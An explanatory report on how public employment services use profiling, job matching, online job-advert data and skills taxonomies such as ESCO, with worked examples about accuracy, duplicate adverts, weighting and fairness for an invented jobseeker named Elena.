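# Automated labour market information and skills matching in public employment services: accuracy and fairness

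## Public employment services and the systems they use

A public employment service is the government body that registers jobseekers, advertises vacancies and offers job-search help and training. Most countries have one, such as France Travail in France, AMS in Austria, VDAB in the Belgian region of Flanders and DYPA in Greece. Some also pay unemployment benefit. According to *Public Employment Services urged to boost response to labour market shocks* (2026), a release by the World Association of Public Employment Services (WAPES), only 38% of the 75 countries in its survey provide both income support and the full range of labour market programmes.

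Public employment services (PES) have many clients and few staff. *Trends in PES* (Jalvingh, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) found that 20 of the 32 services in the European network cut staff between 2023 and 2025. In Greece, the average counsellor had 665 clients in May 2024, according to the OECD's *Digital solutions for vulnerable jobseekers*. The World Bank's *AI in public employment services* reports that more than half of Greek jobseekers never meet a counsellor, and that meetings may last less than 15 minutes. Software appeals to these services because it can go through every client's file, which counsellors could not do.

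That software draws on a labour market information system, which consists of the data, classifications and programs that a country uses to collect and publish facts about jobs, workers and skills. Canada's Job Bank, the national employment service's website, describes the skills, abilities and knowledge that more than 900 occupations typically require. It also compares pairs of occupations, showing wages, vacancy numbers and how long a worker would need to move from the first to the second, given the education and training on offer. Greece's employment service can obtain employment, tax and social security data through a state data exchange. Finland's job platform imports adverts from other sites and forwards its own to EURES, the European job-mobility portal.

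### From registration to the caseworker meeting

Elena is an invented jobseeker. She is 47 and lost her job when the hotel where she had worked as a receptionist for eleven years closed. Her employment service is a composite of several real ones, and the percentages given for her are made up.

Elena, a hypothetical jobseeker, registers online with her public employment service. The OECD's *The use of digital technologies to enhance Nordic PES provision* reports that 95% of services in member countries have digital registration. In Europe, registration is fully digital in five of the 32 services, mixes online and in-person steps in 20, and is still entirely in person in Romania. Elena enters her age, education, last job, the work she wants and how far she will travel, and uploads a CV. The service adds its records of her earlier spells of unemployment. Every later calculation uses these entries,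 so a mistake in them can affect all the results.

Software then builds a skills profile from the CV. It picks out phrases such as "handled group bookings" and links each to an entry in a skills taxonomy, a standard list of occupations and skills such as the European Union's ESCO. France Travail already analyses CVs this way, according to the OECD's *Improving Public Employment Services through Artificial Intelligence in France and Greece*, and Luxembourg's service uses algorithms to extract skills from vacancies. Elena trained new colleagues and drew up the staff rota, but her profile lists neither skill because her CV doesn't mention them. A skills test might have identified them, but only 40% of services in OECD countries have a digital tool for testing skills.

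The service then shows Elena some vacancies. Matching means scoring how well a jobseeker and a vacancy fit, and a job recommender system ranks vacancies by such a score and displays the highest. Broecke (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labour Market Matching*, uses "matching" more broadly, for the whole path from writing a job description to negotiating a salary. According to Körtner and Bonoli (2021), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Delivery of Public Employment Services*, VDAB's matching tool, JobNet, estimates the probability of a match from associations between keywords in jobseekers' profiles and in vacancy texts. Such a tool saves a caseworker from searching a large database by hand. It can also find jobs that the person was not looking for, and Elena's list includes jobs at hotel reception desks, a clinic's front desk and a car-hire counter.

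The service also calculates a risk score for each jobseeker. This is called profiling, and it uses past records to predict a person's chance of finding work or risk of long-term unemployment. Some services profile by fixed rules about age or qualifications, some leave it to the caseworker's judgement, and many combine methods. Statistical profiling uses the records of earlier jobseekers whose outcomes the service knows. A model estimates how characteristics such as education, work history and local vacancies were related to finding a job, then applies those relationships to new jobseekers. Models differ widely in how much information they use. VDAB's model uses more than 400 characteristics of each person, while the Dutch service began with 550 candidate items and reduced them to 20, nearly all from an online questionnaire.

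VDAB predicts each jobseeker's chance of finding work within six months and uses this score to sort them into colour groups. Scores below 35% are red, 35% to just under 50% orange, 50% to just under 65% yellow, and 65% or higher green. People who cannot be scored because data are missing go into a black group. Counsellors contact the red and black groups first and the others as capacity allows. Someone who scores 40% is orange and may wait, while someone who scores 34% is red and would be among the first contacted, although a difference of six percentage points may mean little for any one person.

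Elena's score also would not carry over to another country, because services define "high risk" differently. The Netherlands predicts unemployment lasting more than 12 months, Sweden more than six, and Austria's model predicts the chance of getting an unsubsidised job. None of these scores refers to a particular vacancy. Elena could be an excellent fit for the clinic job and still have a poor risk score, because few people with her age and history in her region have found work quickly.

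At last she meets a caseworker. In Norway the computer only proposes a category, which a counsellor has to confirm, and Dutch counsellors may change the profile during the conversation. But the caseworker also faces a decision that the risk score does not settle: should Elena get a computer course, a wage subsidy that makes her cheaper to hire, or simply time to search? Choosing which programme or support a jobseeker is offered is targeting, and it calls for a different prediction. For each programme, the model has to estimate

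gain from the programme = chance of a job with it − chance of a job without it.

Suppose a jobseeker, Elena, has a 40% chance of finding work within six months without help, 43% after a course and 52% with a subsidy. Another jobseeker, Tomas, has a 20% chance without help and 21% with either programme. Profiling ranks Tomas first because he is less likely to find work without help. A service that wanted the most additional jobs from one subsidy would give it to Elena. Körtner and Bonoli treat the choice between helping the person in most need and helping the person who gains most as a matter of policy objectives, because it cannot be settled with statistics.

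The gain is also much harder to estimate than the risk. Past records show what happened to a person who took the course, but not what would have happened without it, so the model must rely on comparisons between similar people. To have enough past cases, developers also group programmes into broad categories such as "computer training", but a caseworker needs to know which course to book. Canada, the United States and Switzerland all tried targeting systems and abandoned them. In Canada the models often steered most clients to the same programme, and different models gave very different recommendations.

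### How common the tools are

*A new dawn for public employment services*, a 2024 OECD paper, reports that half of the services in member countries use AI, most often to match jobseekers with vacancies. This is the most widely cited figure on their use of AI, but it comes from a questionnaire sent out in spring 2023. The questionnaire also asked what the services' digital tools do, with or without AI.

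| What the digital tool does | Share of services in OECD countries, spring 2023 |
|---|---|
| Profiles jobseekers | 78% |
| Creates or manages individual action plans | 71% |
| Lets jobseekers search for training | 63% |
| Shows how far a jobseeker's skills are from an occupation | 59% |
| Suggests careers from employers' demands and past career moves | 45% |
| Suggests careers from the jobseeker's interests | 43% |
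| Tests skills | 40% |
| Finds and contacts potential clients | 38% |
| Targets programmes | 34% |

Much of this is conventional software. Although 78% of services have a profiling tool, only about one in six uses AI for profiling, and logistic regression and other traditional regression models remain common. Targeting tools are the rarest in the table, which is consistent with the difficulties just described.

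The newest European count is higher. Jalvingh and colleagues surveyed the 32 services between April and June 2025 and report that 19 use AI. The European Commission's *Trends in PES* (2026), a news item about the same report, gives 63% and says that this refers to profiling or matching. The 19 is the better figure because the report lists the services by name, but it covers any use of AI. Germany is on the list for testing document recognition and internal knowledge management. Norway is also listed, though its service reports that it does not match jobseekers to vacancies. Its chatbot, Frida, handles as many daily inquiries as 70 to 80 advisers would, according to the Nordic Labour Journal's *Nordic employment services adopt AI in reform drive* (2025). The share of European services that match or profile with AI is thus probably well below 60%. The difference between half and 60% is also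 not evidence of growth, since the two surveys cover different countries.

Outside this group, adoption looks far lower. WAPES reports that 4% of the 78 services in its worldwide survey, or about three, use AI-enabled tools such as chatbots. Yet 17 European services told Jalvingh and colleagues that they had AI chatbots. Either few of those 17 took part in the worldwide survey or the two surveys defined such tools differently. The 4% figure is reasonable evidence that these tools are rare in poorer countries, but it is too uncertain to show how rare.

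In 2024 the Greek public employment service introduced JOBmatch, an app that matches people directly to jobs in tourism and hospitality, with plans to extend it to other sectors. Sweden's service introduced a set of tools in 2024 and 2025, including generative chatbots, predictions of job outcomes and software that looks for discriminatory wording in job adverts. Chronicle.lu's *ADEM Launches Tender for New Skills-Based Employment Platform* (2026) reported that Luxembourg's employment agency announced in July 2026 that it was developing a new platform built around skills.

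Ohio launched JobMatch, one of the latest of these systems, in November 2026. A user of the state's job site uploads a résumé or answers a few questions, and the tool builds a skills profile, recommends jobs and suggests next steps. A private company, FutureFit AI, supplies the technology. The Vindicator's *ODJFS launches JobMatch, a new skills-based job search tool* (2026) reports that anyone who uses the site can try it, but that the state will first promote it to people on unemployment benefits, hoping that they will find good jobs sooner and keep them longer. The state could measure both outcomes by tracking users' employment.

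California announced a similar-looking tool a month earlier, but it only helps recruit for the state government. It reads a résumé and suggests state job classifications. Nearly 8,000 people had submitted résumés or other information to the prototype by October 2026, according to *CalCareers Develops AI for Job Seekers* (2026). The governor's office says that the website stores none of this information, which is good for privacy but will make it difficult to find out whether anyone got a job through the tool.

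### Accuracy, effects and fairness

Whether these systems work depends on whether their data and predictions are correct, whether using them improves outcomes for jobseekers, and whether errors and benefits are spread evenly across groups. Researchers use different kinds of evidence to answer each question. User numbers and adoption rates do not measure any of the three.

Accuracy figures are easy to report but can be misleading. Estonia's public employment service has a tool that estimates a jobseeker's chances of finding work and of becoming unemployed again, and the OECD cites a figure of 95% correct predictions for it. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how common each outcome is. If 90 out of 100 people find work within the period, a model that predicts success for everyone will be right 90% of the time but will miss all 10 people who needed help.

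An accurate prediction does not help a jobseeker by itself. Elena's 40% may be exactly right, but she will be no better off if the caseworker ignores it, the useful course is full or the region has no suitable vacancies. To learn whether a tool helps, researchers have to compare people whose service used it with similar people whose service did not. Such studies are scarce. Körtner and Bonoli noted in 2021 that most profiling projects had not published their effects on employment or other labour market outcomes. One exception was an American programme that profiled people claiming unemployment insurance. A study of it found that claimants spent less time in the insurance system.

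A more accurate profiling model can be less fair. When researchers compared a prototype of the Flemish profiling model with a simpler set of rules, the prototype was right more often (66% against 58%) but was also more likely to discriminate against jobseekers of foreign origin. The harm from this depends partly on how the service uses the score. Employers' discrimination makes it harder to find work, so a model that learns from past hiring may correctly give a higher risk score to people who face it. These people would get help sooner from a service that calls high-risk jobseekers first, but the same score would exclude them from training if the service kept its places for people likely to find work quickly.

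## Where the labour market data come from and what they miss

Employment services learn about employers' needs mainly from job adverts and employer surveys, and about jobseekers from the services' own records. Each source leaves out some jobs or some people. A recommender system cannot suggest a vacancy missing from its database, and a profiling model built on registered jobseekers may be wrong about people who seldom register.

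Online adverts are the most detailed of these sources. *Skills-OVATE*, a free website run by Cedefop, the European Union's vocational training agency, uses them to show which occupations and skills employers ask for in 32 European countries. Cedefop develops the underlying data system with Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. In 2022 the system drew about 65 million adverts from 413 websites (Eurostat, *Reference Metadata in Euro SDMX Metadata Structure*, 2023). Official vacancy surveys are much less detailed. Eurostat's survey-based figures cover countries and industries but not occupations, regions or skills (Leythienne and Homa, *Covering gaps in job vacancy statistics using OJAs*, 2025).

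### From websites to published counts

Cedefop and Eurostat's *Delivering evidence from online job advertisements* (2025) describes how they chose the websites from which they collect adverts. An expert in each country translated search phrases such as "job offers", ran them through Google and noted every job site that came up. The experts recorded each site's features, including how complete its adverts were, and stakeholders decided how much each feature should count. The experts also ranked the sites on popularity, stability and how well their adverts covered the country's occupations. For countries already in the system, only sites in the top two priority groups went through. Iceland and Norway, which were joining for the first time, considered every candidate site so that they could start sooner. A country's advert count therefore depends partly on how its sites were selected.

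Small specialised sites are the most likely to drop out. Eurostat expects the loss to be minor, because aggregators (large sites that copy adverts from other sites) carry many of the same adverts. But if all the employers in a trade advertise only on one small site that no aggregator copies, their adverts will be missing from the data when that site drops out.

Programs then visit the chosen sites daily. Some sites give direct access to their databases. On others, a scraper copies particular fields, such as the job title, from known positions on the page, or a crawler downloads whole pages along with a lot of irrelevant text. Filters remove pages that are not job adverts, such as those for training courses. If a site goes offline or blocks the program, its adverts disappear from that period's data, so an apparent fall in hiring may be a technical fault.

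Employers often post one vacancy on several sites, and aggregators copy it again, so Eurostat removes duplicates in three rounds. The first removes adverts with the same web address or reference number. In the second, software compares descriptions and locations and treats very similar adverts as one. The third follows classification and merges adverts that share a publication date, occupation, place, industry and set of skills. This catches reworded copies, but it could also merge separate jobs. If two clinics in the same town advertise for a receptionist on the same day and ask for the same skills, Eurostat may count only one vacancy.

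Rewording and translation make duplicate adverts hard to find. *Multilingual De-Duplication Strategies* (Pasch, Petridis and Cutura, 2024) describes the entry that came second for accuracy in a Eurostat contest to find duplicates among 112,000 adverts in about 24 languages. The contest used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged pairs that really are duplicates with the share of all duplicates found. Simple text cleaning scored 0.99 on identical adverts. On reworded or translated ones, a multilingual language model scored 0.60. Translating everything into English first raised this to 0.82, and adding rules about company names, languages and locations raised it to 0.89. Company name and location are two of the best clues, but the name was missing from about a quarter of the adverts and the location from about half.

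The contest does not show how common duplicates are in practice, because Eurostat created its duplicates from unique adverts. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026) gives some idea of how many survive cleaning. The researchers collected adverts for machine learning and software jobs and ran three automated checks, for exact copies, near-identical texts and paraphrases, but the people labelling the adverts still found 39 duplicates, about 4% of the collection. The sample is small and covers one line of work, so the rate could be quite different for cleaners or nurses.

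Software next assigns each advert an occupation by comparing its job title with those in ISCO, the International Standard Classification of Occupations, whose most detailed level has over 400 groups. When nothing matches, a model trained on past examples chooses the group. Each language has its own dictionary and model, so accuracy varies between languages. In a pilot, Cedefop and Eurostat compared this system with one that uses large language models and checked both against experts' judgements.

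| Adverts from | Correct ISCO group, current system | Correct ISCO group, language models |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 94% | 96% |
| Italy | 70% | 75% |
| Germany | 67% | 78% |
| Spain | 66% | 81% |
| Finland | 46% | 63% |

The current system is more likely to put a Finnish advert in a wrong group than in the right one. The accuracy figures for both methods may also be too high, because they are based on 645 of the 1,897 Finnish adverts that the experts looked at. Those 645 are probably the adverts for which a language model had suggested at least one label that the experts accepted, and the others are likely to be harder to classify.

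The better method is still at the pilot stage because it takes too much computing time. A language model takes about three seconds to classify one advert, so classifying 100 million adverts one at a time would take about nine and a half years. The pilot team instead used the models to turn each advert and each occupation into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and then looked for the closest pairs.

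Even a correct occupation code can be uninformative. ISCO group 3119, for technicians "not elsewhere classified", puts aviation safety officers together with footwear product developers, and a few such catch-all groups contain over 10% of all adverts. A caseworker who sees demand rising in one of them learns little about which course to book. The software that extracts skills from the advert text also makes errors.

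Location is missing more often than occupation. In the third quarter of 2023, Eurostat could place 79% of adverts in a large region and 71% in a smaller one. The rest count in national totals but are missing from regional tables. A region whose employers often leave out the location will therefore seem to have less demand for labour than it does.

Eurostat releases the data one to two months after the period ends. When a classification changes, it also recalculates earlier years so that a new list of skills is not mistaken for a change in the labour market. Eurostat also publishes the online job advertisement rate, which is the number of adverts divided by the number of employees in an occupation or region. Leythienne and Homa checked the underlying data and concluded that users can rely on each occupation's share of adverts, but not on the absolute numbers.

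Lightcast, a commercial supplier formerly called Burning Glass Technologies, sells similar counts. Its *Occupation Benchmark Metrics* defines "demand" for an occupation as the number of unique job postings in a region, although a posting is only a sign of demand. Some of Lightcast's other measures, such as the skills that define an occupation, come from a proprietary model. An employment service that buys these measures gets local detail without running its own crawlers, but it can't inspect how they were made. Cedefop and Eurostat make their dictionaries and training data available under open licences, so outsiders can check them for mistakes.

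### How adverts compare with official figures

A job advert does not always correspond to one vacancy. Eurostat counts a job as vacant if the post is paid and is new, empty or about to become empty, and the employer is actively looking for someone from outside to fill it. A restaurant may post one advert for ten kitchen porter vacancies, and an agency may keep an advert up to collect CVs when it has no vacancy. Vacancy surveys usually count the jobs open at a given moment, while websites show new adverts as they appear. To convert one into the other, analysts need to know how long each vacancy stays open, which websites do not show reliably.

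Older comparisons found that online data covered less than half of all vacancies. *Estimating the number of entities with vacancies using administrative and online data* (Beręsewicz, Cherniaiev and Pater, 2021) cites a study that put the adverts on one American site, CareerBuilder, at 35% of US vacancies, and a British dataset that covered 40% of the vacancies in the official survey. The missing jobs also differ from the advertised ones, which makes the low coverage a bigger problem.

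Napierala, Kvetan and Branka (2022), in *Assessing the representativeness of online job advertisements*, compared online adverts in EU countries with the official vacancy survey and the labour force survey of households, using data from the last quarter of 2020. The labour force survey does not ask about vacancies, so they used the number of people who had started or changed jobs in the previous three months instead. They counted an occupation as correctly represented if its share of adverts fell within the survey's margin of error. Highly skilled occupations were over-represented in every country but Estonia, and middle- and low-skilled ones were under-represented. Capitals and industrial regions were also over-represented, and rural regions were under-represented. Results for industries varied more by country, though adverts for education, hotels and restaurants, and real estate mostly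 matched the surveys.

Some of the gap between adverts and hires for skilled jobs may be real demand. If hospitals advertise 100 specialist posts and fill only 40 because the posts are hard to fill, comparing adverts with new hires would count the other 60 as bias. The comparison therefore cannot separate over-advertising from the shortages that a shortage list is meant to detect.

*Adaptively selecting occupations to detect skill shortages from online job ads* (2019) compared Australian job adverts from Burning Glass with official employment data for 2018. Managers and professionals accounted for 52.8% of adverts and 36.2% of jobs, and nearly all of that difference came from professionals. Employment is an imperfect benchmark, however, because occupations with high turnover need more adverts. The average advertised salary ranged from about 89,000 to 99,000 Australian dollars, when the average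 full-time wage was about 83,000.

American data are skewed in the same way. The National Labor Exchange gathers adverts from employers and state job banks, and _Extracting O*NET Features from the NLx Corpus_ (2025) reports that management, computing, health and business occupations make up a much larger share of its adverts than of US employment. For some occupations, the gap also changes noticeably from year to year. This is worse than a constant bias because a change in who advertises can look like a change in demand.

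Health workers are over-represented in the American adverts but seem to be under-represented in European ones. Eurostat warns, in a release that EU Reporter republished, that public-sector occupations such as teachers and healthcare workers are less likely to appear online and so rank too low in its figures, while IT jobs may rank too high. Leythienne and Homa found the ranking of schoolteachers so implausible that they considered dropping them from the published data. A list based on adverts might omit teachers even in a region that is short of them.

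*How well do online job postings match national sources*, an OECD comparison of Lightcast data with official vacancies in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, found a considerably better match by region than by occupation or industry. The match also varies by country. Indeed Hiring Lab's *Comparing Indeed Data with Public Employment Statistics* (2024) compared the job site's own adverts with official vacancy statistics and found a very similar mix of sectors overall. Every country still had some over- or under-represented sectors, though not always the same ones.

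Comparable gaps by education are harder to measure, partly because Eurostat's vacancy survey does not break its figures down by education. The pattern by occupation suggests that adverts over-represent jobs for graduates, since most professional jobs require a degree.

Official surveys have errors too, so when adverts and a survey disagree, part of the difference may come from errors in the survey. *Jak wnioskowac o zapotrzebowaniu na kwalifikacje na podstawie ogloszen*, a Polish presentation on using adverts to infer demand for qualifications, puts the completeness of Poland's survey at about 60% and falling. It cites an estimate by Beręsewicz and colleagues that the survey misses 10–15% of employers with at least one vacancy, mostly through non-response and under-reporting. Finland's public employers struggle to count their vacancies because individual departments do the hiring.

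### What weighting can and cannot repair

Weighting means counting some adverts more heavily than others so that their mix matches a trusted source. The weight for a group is its share in the trusted source divided by its share of adverts. The Australian figures give these weights:

| Group | Share of adverts | Share of jobs | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 39.5% | 23.7% | 0.60 |
| Managers | 13.3% | 12.5% | 0.94 |
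| Everyone else | 47.2% | 63.8% | 1.35 |

After weighting, an advert for a professional counts as 0.6 of an advert. This helps answer questions about what adverts contain, such as how many employers ask for a driving licence, because professionals no longer dominate the average. The weighted adverts cannot show which of these groups is most in demand, because they have exactly the same mix as existing jobs. *Burning Glass Technologies' data use in policy-relevant analysis* (Cammeraat and Squicciarini, 2021) proposed weights of this kind, based on employment by occupation, for six countries.

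Weighting also assumes that, within a group, advertised jobs resemble unadvertised ones. *Enhancing the Demand for Labour survey by including skills* (2019), which weights Polish adverts to a national survey to estimate demand for 11 skills, states the assumption that the characteristics known from both sources explain which jobs are advertised. Suppose hotels advertise online for receptionists who speak three languages and fill their other reception jobs through acquaintances. Giving receptionist adverts a higher weight would then exaggerate the demand for languages. If an occupation has no adverts, its estimated demand stays at zero whatever the weight.

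Duplicate adverts can also inflate the apparent demand for some occupations more than others. In a hypothetical region, a service ranks occupations by adverts per 100 employees. The adverts for nurses include a few duplicates and those for welders include none, but recruitment agencies have posted many of the software jobs several times.

| Occupation | Employees | Distinct adverts | True rate | Adverts with duplicates | Published rate |
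|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 10,000 | 500 | 5.0 | 520 | 5.2 |
| Welders | 6,000 | 270 | 4.5 | 270 | 4.5 |
| Software developers | 8,000 | 320 | 4.0 | 448 | 5.6 |

Software developers move from last place to first. If the service used this list to fund one training course, it would choose the occupation with the least need of the three. The error arises because duplication rates differ between occupations; the 4% of duplicates among nurses would have done no harm on their own.

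Suppose the official survey gives a total of 1,090 vacancies for the region, while the service has counted 1,238 adverts. Multiplying every count by 1,090/1,238, or 0.88, corrects the total but lowers all three rates by the same proportion, to 4.6, 4.0 and 4.9, so their order is still wrong. Separate weights for each occupation would correct the order, but they require a vacancy count for each occupation, and a service with those counts could rank the occupations without the adverts.

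### The services' own records

Employment services also hold data that no website has: who is looking for work, what jobs they say they want, what they apply for and whether they find a job. Employers in many countries must report vacancies to the service, so its data include some jobs that would not otherwise appear online.

The data start with the list of registered jobseekers, which does not include everyone without work. People often register because they have to do so to claim benefit. Those who have used up their entitlement, never earned it or are returning to work after years of caring for relatives have less reason to sign up. Many people who want to change jobs don't register either, although they compete for the same vacancies.

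Stated preferences come from a form that people fill in once, often in the first days of unemployment. Elena put down hotel reception because that was the work she knew. If she later becomes willing to try a clinic but nobody updates the form, the service's record of her preferences will be out of date. Applications are better evidence of what people want, but the service sees only those that go through its own site or that a jobseeker reports. If Elena applies for three jobs there and ten elsewhere, the service may see only the three.

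Records of hires are the most valuable data for building predictions, and they have the most gaps. A service can learn of a hire from the jobseeker, from the employer, or through a link to social security data such as the one Greece has. Such a link typically identifies the employer and the start date but not the advert, so tools that rely on matching hires to vacancies use a smaller set of records, biased towards jobs that people found through the service. Cash jobs do not appear in the social security register. Self-employment and cross-border work may also be missing, depending on what the register covers, and some people stop contacting the service when they find work.

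Unrecorded hires can make one group look less employable than another. Suppose that in each of two groups, 50 of 100 jobseekers find work within six months. The first group mostly takes formal jobs, and the service records 45 of the 50 hires. In the second group, many take cash work or jobs abroad, and the service records 30. A model trained on these records will estimate a 45% chance of finding work for the first group and 30% for the second, although the real chance was 50% for both.

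Lack of internet access affects several of these records at once. People without a connection are less likely to register where registration is mainly digital, and will leave fewer clicks and applications if a counsellor registers them in person. Employers' use of social media to recruit also varies by country. In 2019 over 60% of enterprises in Malta and the Netherlands used it, but only about 10% in Bulgaria, according to Napierala and colleagues. They also report that one in three people in Europe used the internet to look for work that year, but this share is of all people, including those not looking for a job, so it doesn't measure exclusion. Digital records can miss a whole age group, as with the over-55s in Barcelona.

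These gaps overlap most in poorer countries. The International Labour Organization estimated in 2024 that nearly 90% of India's workers were informally employed, with no social protection or formal contract. When a builder in India hires a labourer by word of mouth and pays in cash, there is no advert and no social security record, and the labourer may never have registered with an employment service. Comparing these sources won't reveal the omission, because the labourer is missing from all of them. Fabo and Kurekova (2022), in a review for the same organisation, found that research using online vacancies and CVs had expanded rapidly and spread to more countries. More research of this kind will help with formal jobs in cities, but it can reveal little about work that never appears online.

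### Finding shortages and forecasting demand

A shortage exists when employers can't fill posts on the terms they offer. Adverts show only that employers are looking. Five hundred nursing adverts may mean that hospitals have searched for a year without success, or that they hire quickly and have many posts to fill.

Cedefop tries to tell these apart by combining five signals from adverts into one score for each occupation across the EU: growth in demand, change in the need for digital skills, how long adverts stay online, growth in the share of adverts in a foreign language, and growth in the number of adverts per existing job. Each signal can also have other causes. Adverts may stay up because nobody removed them, and the number per job may rise because more employers have moved their recruitment online. Combining the signals helps if their errors are unrelated, but it helps less when employers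 change their habits, because that would affect several signals at once.

Jobs and Skills Australia, a government agency, surveys employers and reports the fill rate, which is the share of advertised vacancies that they manage to fill, along with the number of total, qualified and suitable applicants for each vacancy. A low fill rate is close to what "shortage" means. The applicant figures also help identify a remedy. If few applicants are qualified, training is the likely remedy. If many are qualified but employers consider them unsuitable, another course may not fix the problem. Because the survey is small, the agency has to pool 12 months of answers to avoid erratic results, so it will notice a sudden shortage late.

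Advert-based figures are nonetheless reaching the public as measures of shortage. Euronews (2026) reported that vacancy rates for software developers, database professionals and life science technicians fell between 2019 and 2023, and that some experts partly blamed automation and AI. Eurostat, which produced the figures, did not think the occupations were shrinking, and the rate for database and network professionals was still 5.1%, well above the average. That figure may be too high, since IT jobs are probably over-represented online. The fall is better evidence than the level, provided IT employers did not change how they advertise.

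Leythienne and Homa found that occupations kept much the same rank from 2019 to 2023. This rules out large swings between data releases, but not consistent gaps in coverage, such as leaving out teachers every year.

Published checks of shortage lists against later hiring are rare. Employment forecasts are easier to check because official counts are published later. In 2009 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that employment would grow by 15.3 million between 2008 and 2018, to about 166 million. Its later figure for 2018 was about 161 million. The forecast total was only 3% too high, but about a third of the predicted growth had not happened. Planners rely on the growth figure to decide how many training places to add. Forecasts for single occupations are usually less accurate than those for the whole economy.

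A service could check its shortage list in a similar way, by keeping the list unchanged for a year and then asking employers which of the occupations had been hard to fill. It would need to compare the result with a simple alternative, such as repeating the previous year's list. Because rankings change so little, the previous year's list would probably do well, and a new system would have to do better to justify its cost.

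## Turning job adverts and CVs into lists of skills

A hotel may advertise for someone to "look after guests from arrival to departure", and a jobseeker may write on her CV that she "ran the front desk". A person can see that these phrases describe much the same work, but software usually has to link each one to an entry in a skills taxonomy before it can compare them. This step, called skill extraction, can go wrong in several ways. For example, if the software misses a skill on the jobseeker's CV, she gets no credit for it when the service scores her against a vacancy.

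### ESCO, O*NET and ROME

ESCO contains 3,039 occupations and 13,939 skills in 28 languages, according to *WorkRB* (De Lange, Deniz and colleagues, 2026), which presents a shared set of tests for job-related AI. ESCO's occupations fit into the groups of ISCO, the international classification that Eurostat applies to adverts, but are much more detailed. Each occupation has a list of essential and optional skills. Each skill has a preferred name, a description and usually some alternative names, such as "greet and seat guests" for "welcome restaurant guests".

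Some of ESCO's alternative names for skills are wrong. Veys, Gasco and Decorte (2026), in *Grading the Unannotated*, checked 30 that share few words with the preferred name and found that about 10% were not valid. For example, ESCO gives "appraise sizable goods" as another name for "assess seizable goods".

The European Commission began work on ESCO in 2010, because the member states' separate classifications made it harder to match people with jobs across borders. It released the first full version in 2017, according to Dublin Core, a metadata standards organisation. Version 1.2 followed in 2024 and concentrated on the green and digital transition (Tena, *ASSETs+ has contributed to the new version of the European classification*, 2024). Version 1.2.1 was a smaller update that corrected translations, deleted duplicate names and shortened some occupations' overlong skill lists (European Commission,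 *ESCO v1.2.1*, 2025). Minor updates like this one add no new skills, so if employers start asking for one between major versions, the software has to leave it out or link it to an older skill.

The American taxonomy, O*NET, rates its occupations on the same general abilities, skills and types of knowledge. These ratings make it easy to compare two jobs, but give less detail about the particular tasks that a receptionist or a welder must master. O*NET lists software skills separately.

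O*NET also changes more often than ESCO. Its release log, _What's New?_ (2026), records new data from workers and experts for 208 occupations in August 2026. For a February release, staff used employers' adverts to update job titles for 635 occupations. They also use adverts to list the software that employers want, which keeps the list current but may under-represent software used in jobs that employers seldom advertise online.

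France Travail maintains its own scheme, ROME, which gives each group of occupations a letter and four digits. Hotel reception is G1703, where G covers hotels, catering, tourism and leisure. Each entry lists the job titles employers use and the skills the work requires. Many other countries have national schemes, so a vacancy coded in one of them needs an ESCO equivalent before a service abroad can match it easily. Each translation between schemes can introduce errors.

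### From a sentence to a taxonomy entry

The advert sentences that Veys and colleagues used for testing include "Can you motivate and set the direction for your employees?" A typical system would process this one in three steps.

The first step is to find the skill phrase. A model labels each word as the beginning of a phrase, the continuation of one, or neither. Here it should mark everything from "motivate" to "employees". Some systems skip this step and work with the whole sentence.

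The second step is to retrieve candidates from the taxonomy. As in Cedefop and Eurostat's pilot, a language model turns the phrase, and the name or description of every ESCO skill, into lists of numbers. The software then calculates the cosine similarity of the phrase and each skill:

similarity = (sum of the products of matching numbers) ÷ (length of the first list × length of the second),

where the length is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. Real lists have hundreds of numbers, but the calculation is the same with two. Suppose the phrase is (3, 4), "lead others" is (4, 3) and "design hair style" is (4, −3). Each has length 5. The phrase's similarity to "lead others" is (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96, and its similarity to "design hair style" is (12 − 12)/25 = 0. The system keeps the highest-scoring skills.

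The third step is to choose among the possible links. "Lead others" and "supervise staff" are correct, but "guide staff" is not, because its ESCO description is about keeping a team informed of the rules on grants. A system that compares only names could easily choose it. Veys and colleagues had a large language model grade possible links using the descriptions as well, and the model never gave "guide staff" a top grade in any of the 1,873 sentences it considered.

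Adverts imply some skills without naming them. *Efficient Text Encoders for Labor Market Analysis* (Decorte, Van Hautte and colleagues, 2025) includes an advert for a data architect that asks for experience in "scaling an application". One of the skills that the annotator chose for this phrase was "distributed computing", because serving more users often means spreading the work over several computers. But inference can go too far. An advert that asks for "a modern programming language" does not necessarily ask for Python, and Veys and colleagues instructed their grading model not to accept such guesses.

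Occupation coding, which links an advert to an occupation, works in much the same way. *Enhancing Job Matching* (Saroglou, Diamantaras and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 542 adverts from Ethiopia. The software's first choice was the correct ESCO occupation for 54% of adverts when it had only the job title, and for 50% when it had the full text. These figures are well below those that Cedefop and Eurostat reported for British adverts, partly because ESCO has many more occupations than ISCO has groups. ESCO, a European taxonomy, may also fit Ethiopian jobs less well.

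Context can help software identify occupations but hinder it in identifying skills. One advert was for a "Subject Specialist" to teach in a secondary school. A version of the software that first picked out the key phrase linked it to "securities analyst", while a version that used the whole text chose "secondary school teacher". Another advert announced a vacancy and then asked for Java, a programming language. The software suggested the skill "recruit employees" from the whole sentence, but found Java from the phrase alone. Across the English test sentences, the phrase method put a correct skill first 40% of the time and the whole-sentence method 22%. These figures leave out the hardest cases, because Saroglou and colleagues dropped the 981 of 2,406 skill phrases that had no ESCO entry assigned to them.

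### Precision, recall and human agreement

Precision is the share of the listed skills that are correct. Recall is the share of the correct skills that the software found. Suppose an advert asks for ten skills, and the software lists eight, of which four are correct. Precision is 4/8, or 50%, and recall is 4/10, or 40%. F1, the score in Eurostat's duplicates contest, combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 ÷ 0.9 = 0.44.

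A system can raise its recall by listing more skills, but its precision will usually fall. The better balance depends on how the list is used. High recall is worth some errors when a jobseeker can delete mistakes from a suggested list, but if the list goes straight into a match score, a wrong skill may send her to interviews for jobs she cannot do.

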